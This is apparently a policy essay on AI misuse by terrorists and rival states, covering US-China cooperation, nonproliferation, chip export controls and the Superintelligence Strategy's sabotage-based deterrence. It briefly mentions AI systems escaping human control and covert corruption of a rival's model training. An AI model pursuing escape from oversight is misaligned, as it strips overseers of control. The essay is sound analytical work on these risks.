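By early 2026, some American and Chinese specialists saw non-state attackers as a reason for their governments to work together. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, and four participants wrote the essays in *AI risks from non-state actors*.

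To prevent safety arbitrage, Chan proposes common guidelines under which American and Chinese systems would restrict the same cyber, chemical and biological outputs. Agencies and companies in the two countries would also share information about people who had tried to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts, patterns of behaviour and likely aims. Emergency channels would let the governments talk during an attack. A terrorist group might disguise an attack on one country as the work of the other, and a quick call could prevent mistaken retaliation.

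Common guidelines could do much to improve current safeguards. Bergen cites research by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which questioned 27 models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third of the models gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack.

Sharing information about suspects would be harder, because the two governments disagree about who is a terrorist. For example, an American company that gave the Chinese government a Uyghur user's prompts might be helping with the kind of surveillance that Anderljung and Hazell count as misuse. An emergency channel would avoid most of this difficulty, because the governments would only have to agree that neither had attacked the other.

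Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's measures but doubts they are enough. Biological laboratories and computers are harder to inspect than nuclear facilities because they lack the same large physical footprint, and governments have struggled to find a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He thinks such efforts will deter or detect attackers only if the major powers act "with shared purpose" instead of using advanced technology against one another. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a form of coexistence both can accept.

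If he is right, cooperation against terrorists depends on easing the rivalry first. The two Chinese contributors hope that cooperation could come first and build trust. The agreements on nuclear terrorism suggest a middle position, since they required tolerable relations but not an end to the rivalry.

Qi questions the line between states and non-state actors. He wants private companies, researchers and individual developers to take part, as laboratories, health agencies and companies do in the networks that detect disease outbreaks. He also thinks the worst dangers come from combinations, such as an AI tool for designing organisms in a country with weak laboratory oversight. He would start with small steps, including parallel safeguards on chemical and biological outputs and joint discussion of attack scenarios.

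Zheng wants the two countries to agree on "red lines" and then take them to other governments and the United Nations to clarify what states must do to prevent misuse. Zheng also says the resulting regime should focus on the most catastrophic uses and avoid denying technology across the board. Qi sets a similar condition, warning that broad limits on the spread of AI could hold back poorer countries. Neither mentions the American chip controls, but both conditions are hard to reconcile with such broad controls. An American official who fears terrorists might accept looser controls in exchange for cooperation, but one who fears China might suspect that the proposals were meant to loosen the controls.

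### Toner's objection to nonproliferation

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready. She rejects the usual conclusion that the only remedy is a strict and lasting effort to keep capable models from spreading. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which she considers the clearest example of that view, recommends tracking advanced chips, securing the parameters of dangerous models, and building in technical safeguards.

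Her argument rests on two cost trends. Training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Policymakers concerned with the frontier have only a few enormous computing clusters to watch. Policymakers concerned with terrorists have to restrict a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, and more people can afford that capability every year.

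Toner gives no rate of decline, but Amodei estimated in his Senate testimony that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year and that chips doubled in speed every one to two years. Together, these trends would cut the number of chips needed for a fixed capability by a factor of 2.8 to 4 a year. After five years, a model that once took 10,000 chips to train would take between 10 and 55 of the newest chips over the same training time.

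Toner asks readers to imagine a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspectors of AI would likewise end up monitoring people's home computers, intruding on more of the public and stopping fewer attackers over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that a single gaming processor costing under $2,500 can run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it cautions that the real lag may be somewhat longer.

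Toner proposes instead that governments and companies use the time before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. In computer security, they could help operators of critical infrastructure improve their practices and build the best models' skills into widely used defensive software. In biology, they could screen DNA orders, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and expand monitoring for outbreaks. She offers these only as examples, because she is not an expert in either field.

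Few of these measures require an agreement with China. Toner sees it as an advantage that local governments, start-ups and established companies can all contribute without "a massive feat of international coordination". Her plan needs little of the cooperation between rival states that people who fear terrorists usually call for, especially those who think that restricting access is the main remedy.

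She also accuses some advocates of nonproliferation of using misuse as a "fig leaf". When she presses them, they are often at least as worried about AI systems taking over, and they expect such fast progress that restrictions would apply only briefly. She suspects they talk about hackers and bioterrorists because a takeover sounds "wacky". Listeners then hear a case for permanent and intrusive controls that the advocates may not want.

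Her evidence is her own conversations, and she exempts Hendrycks and his co-authors, who she thinks mean what they write. Amodei publicly suggested a related approach in his 2023 testimony, telling senators that it might be best to approach the long-term dangers of autonomous AI "indirectly by addressing more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". He put this in writing, so he was hardly concealing it. Terrorists are no less dangerous because an advocate has other fears too, but those fears are a reason to ask whether the proposed remedy would make sense for misuse alone.

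### Whether delay buys enough time

The best reply to Toner is that defences take time to build, and delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities can provide that time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that society's protective measures depend on how much time passes between a laboratory telling the government about a catastrophic capability and malicious people getting it. *AI and Cheap Weapons* starts from the same falling costs as Toner and concludes that governments have to intervene before powerful systems spread.

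Toner accepts much of this. She favours limited, targeted efforts to delay a capability becoming widely available, and she values the current pattern, where companies keep the best models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She says that delaying open releases by a year or two is not so different from her own view. Better forecasting also helps, because preparation can begin sooner. She still rejects indefinite restriction and thinks the main effort should go into defences. She concedes that her plan could fail if several threats arrive together or the buffer is too short.

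The current estimates cited here all put open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones, which makes a short buffer a serious concern. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for cyber capabilities alone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the leading open-weight model as 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, so public scores may make open models look closer than they are.

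Software defenders may be able to use a lead of that length. After Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some found and fixed flaws in their own products. An essay in Lawfare suggests that a few weeks' notice might have been enough. But vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take much longer, so the lead is least adequate in biology, where Amodei thinks attackers could kill the most people.

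Restricting access also achieves little if defenders waste the time it gives them to prepare. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare this to China's Covid lockdowns, which kept the virus out for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had been vaccinated and the vaccines were less potent. They want governments to decide which hospitals, utilities and ports need help first, fund tools that these organisations can run, and send engineers to install them. The record so far is poor. Aspen Digital finds that Mythos and other new models have sped up the discovery of software flaws but not their repair, and Bengio and colleagues call efforts to build resilience to AI risks "uneven and largely untested".

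Some critics object even to temporary limits. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that restricting open-weight models could leave computer systems less prepared for attack. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls current access restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive in the long run. Toner also doubts that lasting controls are wise, but she criticises opponents of nonproliferation who only object to controls, because the attackers will remain even if the controls are a bad idea.

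### The lone attacker with a virus

People who accept the danger from non-state actors still disagree about which attackers and weapons AI companies should prepare for. On 12 February 2026, *Time* published *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank. Hersman and Nelson (2026) write that the field is too focused on "a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model", which they think leaves terrorist groups and state programmes "dangerously under-examined".

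Hersman and Nelson also object to treating a pandemic virus as a stand-in for other weapons. Making sarin or an improvised explosive involves different steps, so each needs its own safety test. Someone who uses AI for a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, and a company that looks only for attempts to cause a pandemic could miss the warning. They want governments and companies to combine what they know, since governments have classified intelligence about people seeking weapons and companies have data on how suspicious users behave.

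Developers' tests give the complaint some support. At least five of the earlier human trials that *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares dealt only with biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a recent test of the same kind. A few participants played a novice attacker planning to reconstruct one virus, and Reflection compared the help they got from its model Beam with the help available from Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Beam gave less help, and Reflection used this result as one input in judging how much danger releasing Beam would add.

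Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and may not apply to other biological threats. Comparing a new model with an existing one also has a weakness as a safety rule. If every new model only has to be no worse than the most helpful one in circulation, the company with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for the rest.

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies thinks AI companies neglect guns and explosives, which terrorists already use to kill thousands of people every year. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), he compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. He wants companies to hire specialists in conventional weapons, restrict help with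 translating military manuals, and work with police to identify suspicious accounts even when users have not clearly broken the rules. The last proposal would bring back some of the intrusion that Toner wants to avoid.

How companies should divide their effort between viruses and ordinary weapons depends partly on how much AI raises the chance of a pandemic attack, which nobody knows. Suppose such an attack would kill a million people. If AI raises the yearly chance of one by 0.5 percentage points, it adds 5,000 expected deaths a year, which would probably justify the current emphasis on viruses. If it raises the chance by only 0.01 points, it adds 100, and a modest improvement in terrorists' use of ordinary weapons could cause more deaths.

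Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, makes a different complaint, that competition between great powers distracts from terrorist groups and other non-state threats. Both complaints can be true. If companies test mainly for lone novices while governments focus on rival states, organised terrorist groups may get too little attention from either.

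## The case for warning about rival states

Amodei warns about both lone attackers and governments in the same essay. He thinks people should fear the use of AI to seize or keep power "likely substantially more" than attacks by individuals and small groups. A terrorist using a model might kill a great many people once, but a government could combine the same model with an army, intelligence services, a police force and enough computing power to run millions of copies.

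Amodei worries most about swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that picks out everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda tailored to each citizen, and strategic advice. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and some refuse. These tools could remove that check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the same point in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that robotic forces that obey one leader perfectly would end the risk of coups and uprisings, so a dictatorship might never fall.

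Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among possible culprits, because China has the second-strongest AI industry, an autocratic government and a surveillance system that already uses AI against Uyghurs. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, because AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its forces on its own people. He puts autocracies that host large datacentres third and AI companies, including his own, fourth. Terrorists are not on the list, and he considers North Korea a minor risk here because it has no significant AI industry.

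### Why a lead might become permanent

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can be decisive is the 1991 Gulf War. He estimates that the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal at least ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years would match the 1991 gap.

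By this arithmetic, a lead of a few months would be worth only a few years of ordinary progress. Both writers think that could still be enough, because AI can help design better AI. The leading country would improve its systems faster than its rival, and the gap would widen. Amodei calls this a "runaway advantage" and wants to make sure no authoritarian country gains it first.

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei trusts nuclear weapons to protect a country that falls behind in AI. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find every submarine and factories that make thousands of interceptors for each missile. Amodei adds that propaganda and surveillance might subdue a country without a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He concedes that possibly none of this is feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

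A rival state could also catch up through theft. A trained model is a set of files, and whoever copies them gets the model without paying for the research. A terrorist group with a stolen frontier model could run only as many copies as its hardware allowed, while a state with large datacentres could run it at scale immediately and use it to develop the next one. Distillation, in which a new model learns only from the original's outputs, is slower and less complete. Aschenbrenner believed in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their models or the research ideas behind them. He thought a person could explain some of those ideas in an hour's phone call.

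Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. A technological lead may also win battles more reliably than it secures lasting control. The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War had the limited aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait. American forces later had an enormous technological advantage over the Taliban, who still returned to power after 20 years.

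### From "we win, they lose" to a slower race

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave an early and blunt version of the warning about rival states in an essay that his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He agrees that AI will help "criminals, terrorists, and hostile governments" do harm. But he thinks access to something made of "math and code" can't be restricted without a totalitarian government that monitors every computer. He argues that the police can enforce existing laws and that defenders can use AI too.

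Andreessen calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk. He says that China sees AI purely as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and apps such as TikTok. He wants Western companies to develop AI and spread it through the economy as fast as possible. He summarizes the goal as "We win, they lose," as quoted in Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023).

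The two halves of Andreessen's essay are hard to reconcile. If, as he says, anyone can build AI from free courses and published code, China can too, and no Western lead will last long. He can still hope, without contradicting himself, that the West will use AI better than China does.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly so that it can slow down. He thinks that with a two-year lead, it could spend six months checking that its systems were safe and still be ahead, but that with a two-month lead, it would race without any caution. He dismisses an early treaty as "fanciful" because the gains from cheating would be too large. American and Soviet arms control in the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more would have gained little, whereas a few months of secret AI development might bring victory.

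Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only when it was clear that the United States would win. Under the deal, China would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. This plan depends on China's leaders accepting defeat calmly, though he recognises that they might try to sabotage Western projects first. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get an agreement that binds both sides.

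Amodei proposed a similar mix of pressure and reward in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes his "entente strategy", in which allied democracies develop AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then become democratic and share the economic benefits, or face a superior military. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's security interests.

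In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close in some respects to the best American ones. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that export controls had not failed, though many people had concluded from R1 that they had. He judged that the model underlying R1 roughly matched American models 7 to 10 months older, at a lower cost. He had expected this kind of progress, because he estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold each year. He also argued that efficiency would not reduce the demand for chips, because when training gets cheaper, companies generally spend the same money on a better model.

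His case for controls rests on the number of chips that advanced AI would need. He expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000, worth around $1 billion. He argued that smugglers could hide a trade of that size but could hardly hide one worth $100 billion. If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and industry into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time, and they might make that lead last. He said the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's medical and economic benefits.

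In 2026, Amodei still saw China as the adversary and limits on chip sales as the main remedy. That January, he called Washington's move to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China "crazy" in an interview quoted by Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). He also said more than before about the dangers of the winning side's own power. He wanted democracies to ban AI-driven mass surveillance and propaganda at home, and then build an international taboo against the worst abuses.

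Amodei's view of how fast democracies should go changed more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, he said export controls and transparency laws were no longer enough and called for compulsory testing and government power to block dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that he still saw international cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies against autocracies. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, though he still warned that refusing to build AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), from November, proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause but now proposes using some of the lead to work on safety,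 much as Aschenbrenner suggested in 2024.

### Denying chips or selling them

People who agree that China is the adversary disagree about whether to sell it chips. Amodei and his company, Anthropic, oppose selling them. In a 2026 paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic credits the democracies' large advantage in computing power to their companies' inventions and to American export controls, and urges the democracies not to help China catch up. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, and the chipmaker Nvidia want American technology to spread as widely as possible. Sacks defines victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and standards. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own.

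| | Deny China chips | Sell American technology widely |
|---|---|---|
| What winning means | Having transformative AI first | Having most of the world depend on American suppliers |
| When it happens | Probably within a few years | Gradually, with no finish line |
| Effect of selling China a chip | Helps a rival at the most dangerous time | Earns money and keeps a customer |
| Main way it could fail | AI advances slowly while China builds its own chip industry | China uses the chips to catch up before AI becomes decisive |

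Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, states the timing assumption openly in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says China has the engineers, power and money, so hardware is the reason controls matter "for this window". Sriram Krishnan, a Trump adviser, rejected that assumption, calling the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong". His claim looks hard to defend after the advances of 2026. But AI can progress quickly without giving one country a decisive advantage, so the case for selling chips does not depend only on slow progress.

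Whether the United States should sell chips to China depends heavily on the size of that advantage. Suppose the United States gains 10 from selling if AI never becomes decisive, and loses 100 if decisive AI arrives while China is still short of chips. Selling then makes sense only if the chance of the bad outcome is below one in eleven. If the loss is 20, selling makes sense up to a chance of one in three. Someone who thinks AI could bring permanent domination will therefore oppose sales even if there is only a small chance that such AI arrives soon. Amodei reasons this way when he compares the sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

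Denial also works only while China can't make enough chips of its own. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity. Aschenbrenner was less confident in 2024. He estimated that Huawei's chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and noted that chips are only part of a datacentre's cost. He thought China had a good chance of producing them on a large scale within a few years and could build power stations much faster than the United States. If he was right, chip controls make China's AI more expensive without stopping it for long. That may be why he puts more emphasis on protecting American laboratories from spies.

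### Whether China is racing for the same goal

American fears of an AI race with China began in 2017, when China's State Council announced a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. China could pursue that goal by improving its factories, hospitals and weapons without trying to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first, and that only American companies are racing to build AGI. The Transformer article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the two sources are not independent, though the writer also interviewed several China specialists.

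The main evidence is in China's own plans. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, is about using AI throughout industry, with the economy and an ageing population as the most urgent concerns. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks the Communist Party still asks, as it did six years earlier, what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

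Published plans are imperfect evidence, because a government trying to build a decisive weapon might not announce it. But a large AI project would be hard to hide completely, since it would need a great deal of concentrated computing power. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power.

The figures on investment are less persuasive. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion raised by one Chinese start-up, Zhipu AI, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI, but this leaves out large Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many chips as the major American AI companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings draws a broader and stronger contrast. He says that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on datacentres to create AGI, while Chinese developers compete on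 efficiency, adoption and use in physical machines.

Scarce resources may explain part of that difference. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on scale. A supporter of export controls could reply that the controls are working, and that China might join the race if it could buy the chips. Evidence of restraint under the controls is therefore a weak guide to what China would do without them.

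On the other hand, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although Chinese scientists disagree about what that means and some think it requires a robot body. Chinese models are also good enough for American companies to measure their own against. In 2026, Reflection compared its model's biological risks with those of the open-weight Kimi K3. Strong releases show that Chinese companies could take part in a race for AGI, but not that the government has ordered one.

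China's military interest in AI is clearer. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model to gather and process intelligence. The Pentagon more than doubled its request for AI funding between 2021 and 2024, so interest in military AI does not by itself show unusual ambition.

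These findings weaken some versions of the warning more than others. Andreessen's fear of surveillance does not depend on AGI, and China's treatment of the Uyghurs supports it. The claim that China is already racing towards superintelligence has much weaker support. Aschenbrenner made a more conditional claim, about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI. He expected dramatic advances and huge investments in AI to prompt this. China's cautious plans are compatible with his forecast, but they weaken the case for acting as if the Chinese effort had already begun.

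### Whether the warning fulfils itself

If China is not yet racing, American warnings might persuade it to start. Chinese leaders who hear that the United States wants dominance may decide they must not fall behind, and their response would confirm the warning. For this reason, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Talk of a race can also weaken people in China who favour caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

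Distrust also affects how Chinese analysts read American safety proposals. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai acknowledges that Anthropic's idea of a verified pause would need both American and Chinese laboratories to take part, but treats the idea as part of a broader company strategy that includes defence work and political advocacy. Amodei's support for chip controls makes that reading understandable.

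There is still little evidence that the warnings are self-fulfilling, and the dates count somewhat against it. The United States imposed its broad chip controls in 2022, and Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their warnings from 2023 to 2025. If these had already pushed Beijing into a race for AGI, we might expect some sign of it in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, but the plan's wording is cautious. The effect could still appear later or in secret programmes. The influence of the warnings is also hard to separate from that of the chip controls, which gave China a practical reason to build its own industry whatever Americans said.

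In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether deregulation helps them. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win. This belief assumes that a lead will last, that rules substantially slow innovation, and that faster innovation improves security overall. Abiri argues that all three assumptions are false. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. Weaker oversight also makes it easier for hostile states to spread disinformation and for small groups to build biological weapons. If countries deregulate for fear of one another, they all become more vulnerable.

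His evidence on the first point is suggestive, but test scores can converge simply because the best systems are close to the maximum score. Past leads may also be a poor guide if AI begins to improve itself quickly. The argument works best against people who, like Andreessen, use China as a reason to reject regulation. It is weaker against Amodei, who wants both chip controls and compulsory safety tests.

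The usual argument against holding back alone is that it gambles on the rival's intentions. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese leadership wants and that it might behave responsibly with superintelligence. But he points to its record of repression and its threats against Taiwan, and concludes that democracies should not take the chance. In the racing game described earlier, a state that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result. Even Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the journalist Elliot Leavy responded with *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

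Racing also risks the war and loss of control that Katzke and Futerman warn about. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", because each side would have only limited time to disable the other's datacentres before falling permanently behind.

The longer a safeguard delays AI developers, the bigger the gamble on restraint. A wait of 90 days, the longer end of Amodei's proposal, would use up nearly all of the 93-day lead over open-weight models that Raschka measured in December 2026, unless the developers behind also waited. American companies hold some stronger models back from release, so their real lead may be longer. Other measures that Abiri defends, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would cause AI developers almost no delay, so a government could adopt them without trusting China.

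## Strategies that name both adversaries

Terrorists and rival states can both be dangerous, and a policy designed for one may do nothing about the other. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, therefore sets out a single plan with a separate policy for each. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired the NSCAI, whose 2021 report named China as the main rival.

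### Three threats and three responses

The strategy lists three dangers: rival states, "rogue actors" and AI systems that escape human control. Rogue actors include small pariah states as well as terrorist groups, because the strategy divides adversaries by whether they respond to threats rather than by whether they are states. It calls for influencing the intentions of superpowers, which do respond to threats, and limiting the capabilities of rogue actors, which are less predictable.

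For superpowers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the model's training, then openly attack datacentres or power plants with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think this form of deterrence largely exists already, because large datacentres are easy to find and would take three to five times as long to build underground. They reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would see it and try to stop it. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted the United States to win and then offer China terms.

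The plan also includes competitiveness, which mostly means being less dependent on other countries. The United States would make advanced chips at home in case China invades Taiwan, secure a supply of drones free of Chinese parts, and make immigration easier for AI scientists.

Nonproliferation is the policy against terrorists. Uncontrolled AI has no separate policy because the other measures also cover it. Keeping dangerous models from rogue actors makes it harder for someone to set one loose deliberately, and the threat of sabotage discourages states from letting AI systems do AI research without human control.

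Deterrence could make cooperation against terrorists easier. In the earlier example with both adversaries, two states keep strict safeguards only if the lead a state could gain by cheating is worth less than 10. Suppose the lead is worth 15, but the other state has a 40% chance of destroying it through sabotage. Its expected value is then 9, so neither state gains by cheating. This calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war, which could do harm far greater than the value of the lead.

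### Whom the nonproliferation measures are for

The first part of nonproliferation is compute security, which means treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that identify the chips and their buyers, and officials would visit datacentres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also report their location, shut down in a forbidden country, require regular permission to keep running, or block connections to unapproved chips.

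Hendrycks and colleagues say these measures are meant to keep chips from rogue actors, but their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends its chips on to China. The location check is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, so it can usually show which country a chip is in, but not whether a terrorist in a permitted country is using it.

Information security protects the weights (parameters) of trained models and the research behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to stop well-funded terrorist groups and employees who believe everyone should have the technology. They do not aim to keep out the best state spies, because that could take years and drive away Chinese researchers, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. They consider the public release of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction far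 more dangerous than its theft by a superpower, so they propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

The third part is safeguards on the models that companies offer to the public. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check who their customers are, so that a virologist with a legitimate need can get fuller access. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable for serious misuse. These measures can stop a terrorist who depends on a company's service, but a state with its own AI industry can train a model without the safeguards.

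| Measure | Main target | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licences, inspections and location checks | Rogue actors, according to the plan | Excluded as a buyer, but needed to track the chips it already has |
| Protection of model weights | Terrorists and disloyal employees | Its best spies could probably still get in |
| Ban on publishing expert-level virology models | Terrorists | Its companies would have to comply |
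| Refusals, filters and customer checks | Terrorists using a company's service | Its companies would need similar safeguards |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states | A target that can make the same threat |
| Domestic chips and secure drone supplies | Rival states | A competitor |

Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution". They want it to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. This is close to what Toner recommends, although she reads their plan as an attempt to restrict access indefinitely.

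### The Senate framework of April 2024

Almost a year earlier, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had also named both adversaries, but proposed one set of rules to counter them. Their announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, warned of misuse by "foreign adversaries, terrorists, and less sophisticated bad actors". It also said American industry should develop and keep an advantage over foreign adversaries.

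The proposal, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers models that are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report and vet big customers, especially foreign ones. Developers would notify the government before training a model, protect it from theft, and build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They would then need a licence to release it. A low-risk model could be open-source, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers.

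Vetting foreign customers is most useful against a rival state that wants to train its own model, and the release licence is most useful against terrorists. The framework has no equivalent of the sabotage threat and no plan for agreements with other governments. It also leaves out the strategy's third threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected to this omission in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024).

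A threshold based on computing power misses a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Amodei estimated in 2023, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024 would take only a quarter as many in 2026. It would no longer require a licence, although it would be just as useful to a terrorist. The senators planned regular reviews at which regulators could lower the threshold, but the regulators would then have to supervise more developers. Licensing also works only on companies within the government's reach, so Washington can forbid a company in California to publish a model's weights but cannot forbid a company in Beijing to do so.

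### How a rival's model reaches a terrorist

A Chinese company might publish a model's weights to attract customers, and a terrorist can then download them. Unlike state sponsorship of terrorism, this requires no contact or common aim between the government and the terrorist, so deterrence would have little effect. Hendrycks and colleagues add that users can train an open model further on dangerous material, such as virology papers. New techniques can also make an open model more capable than it was when its developer tested it.

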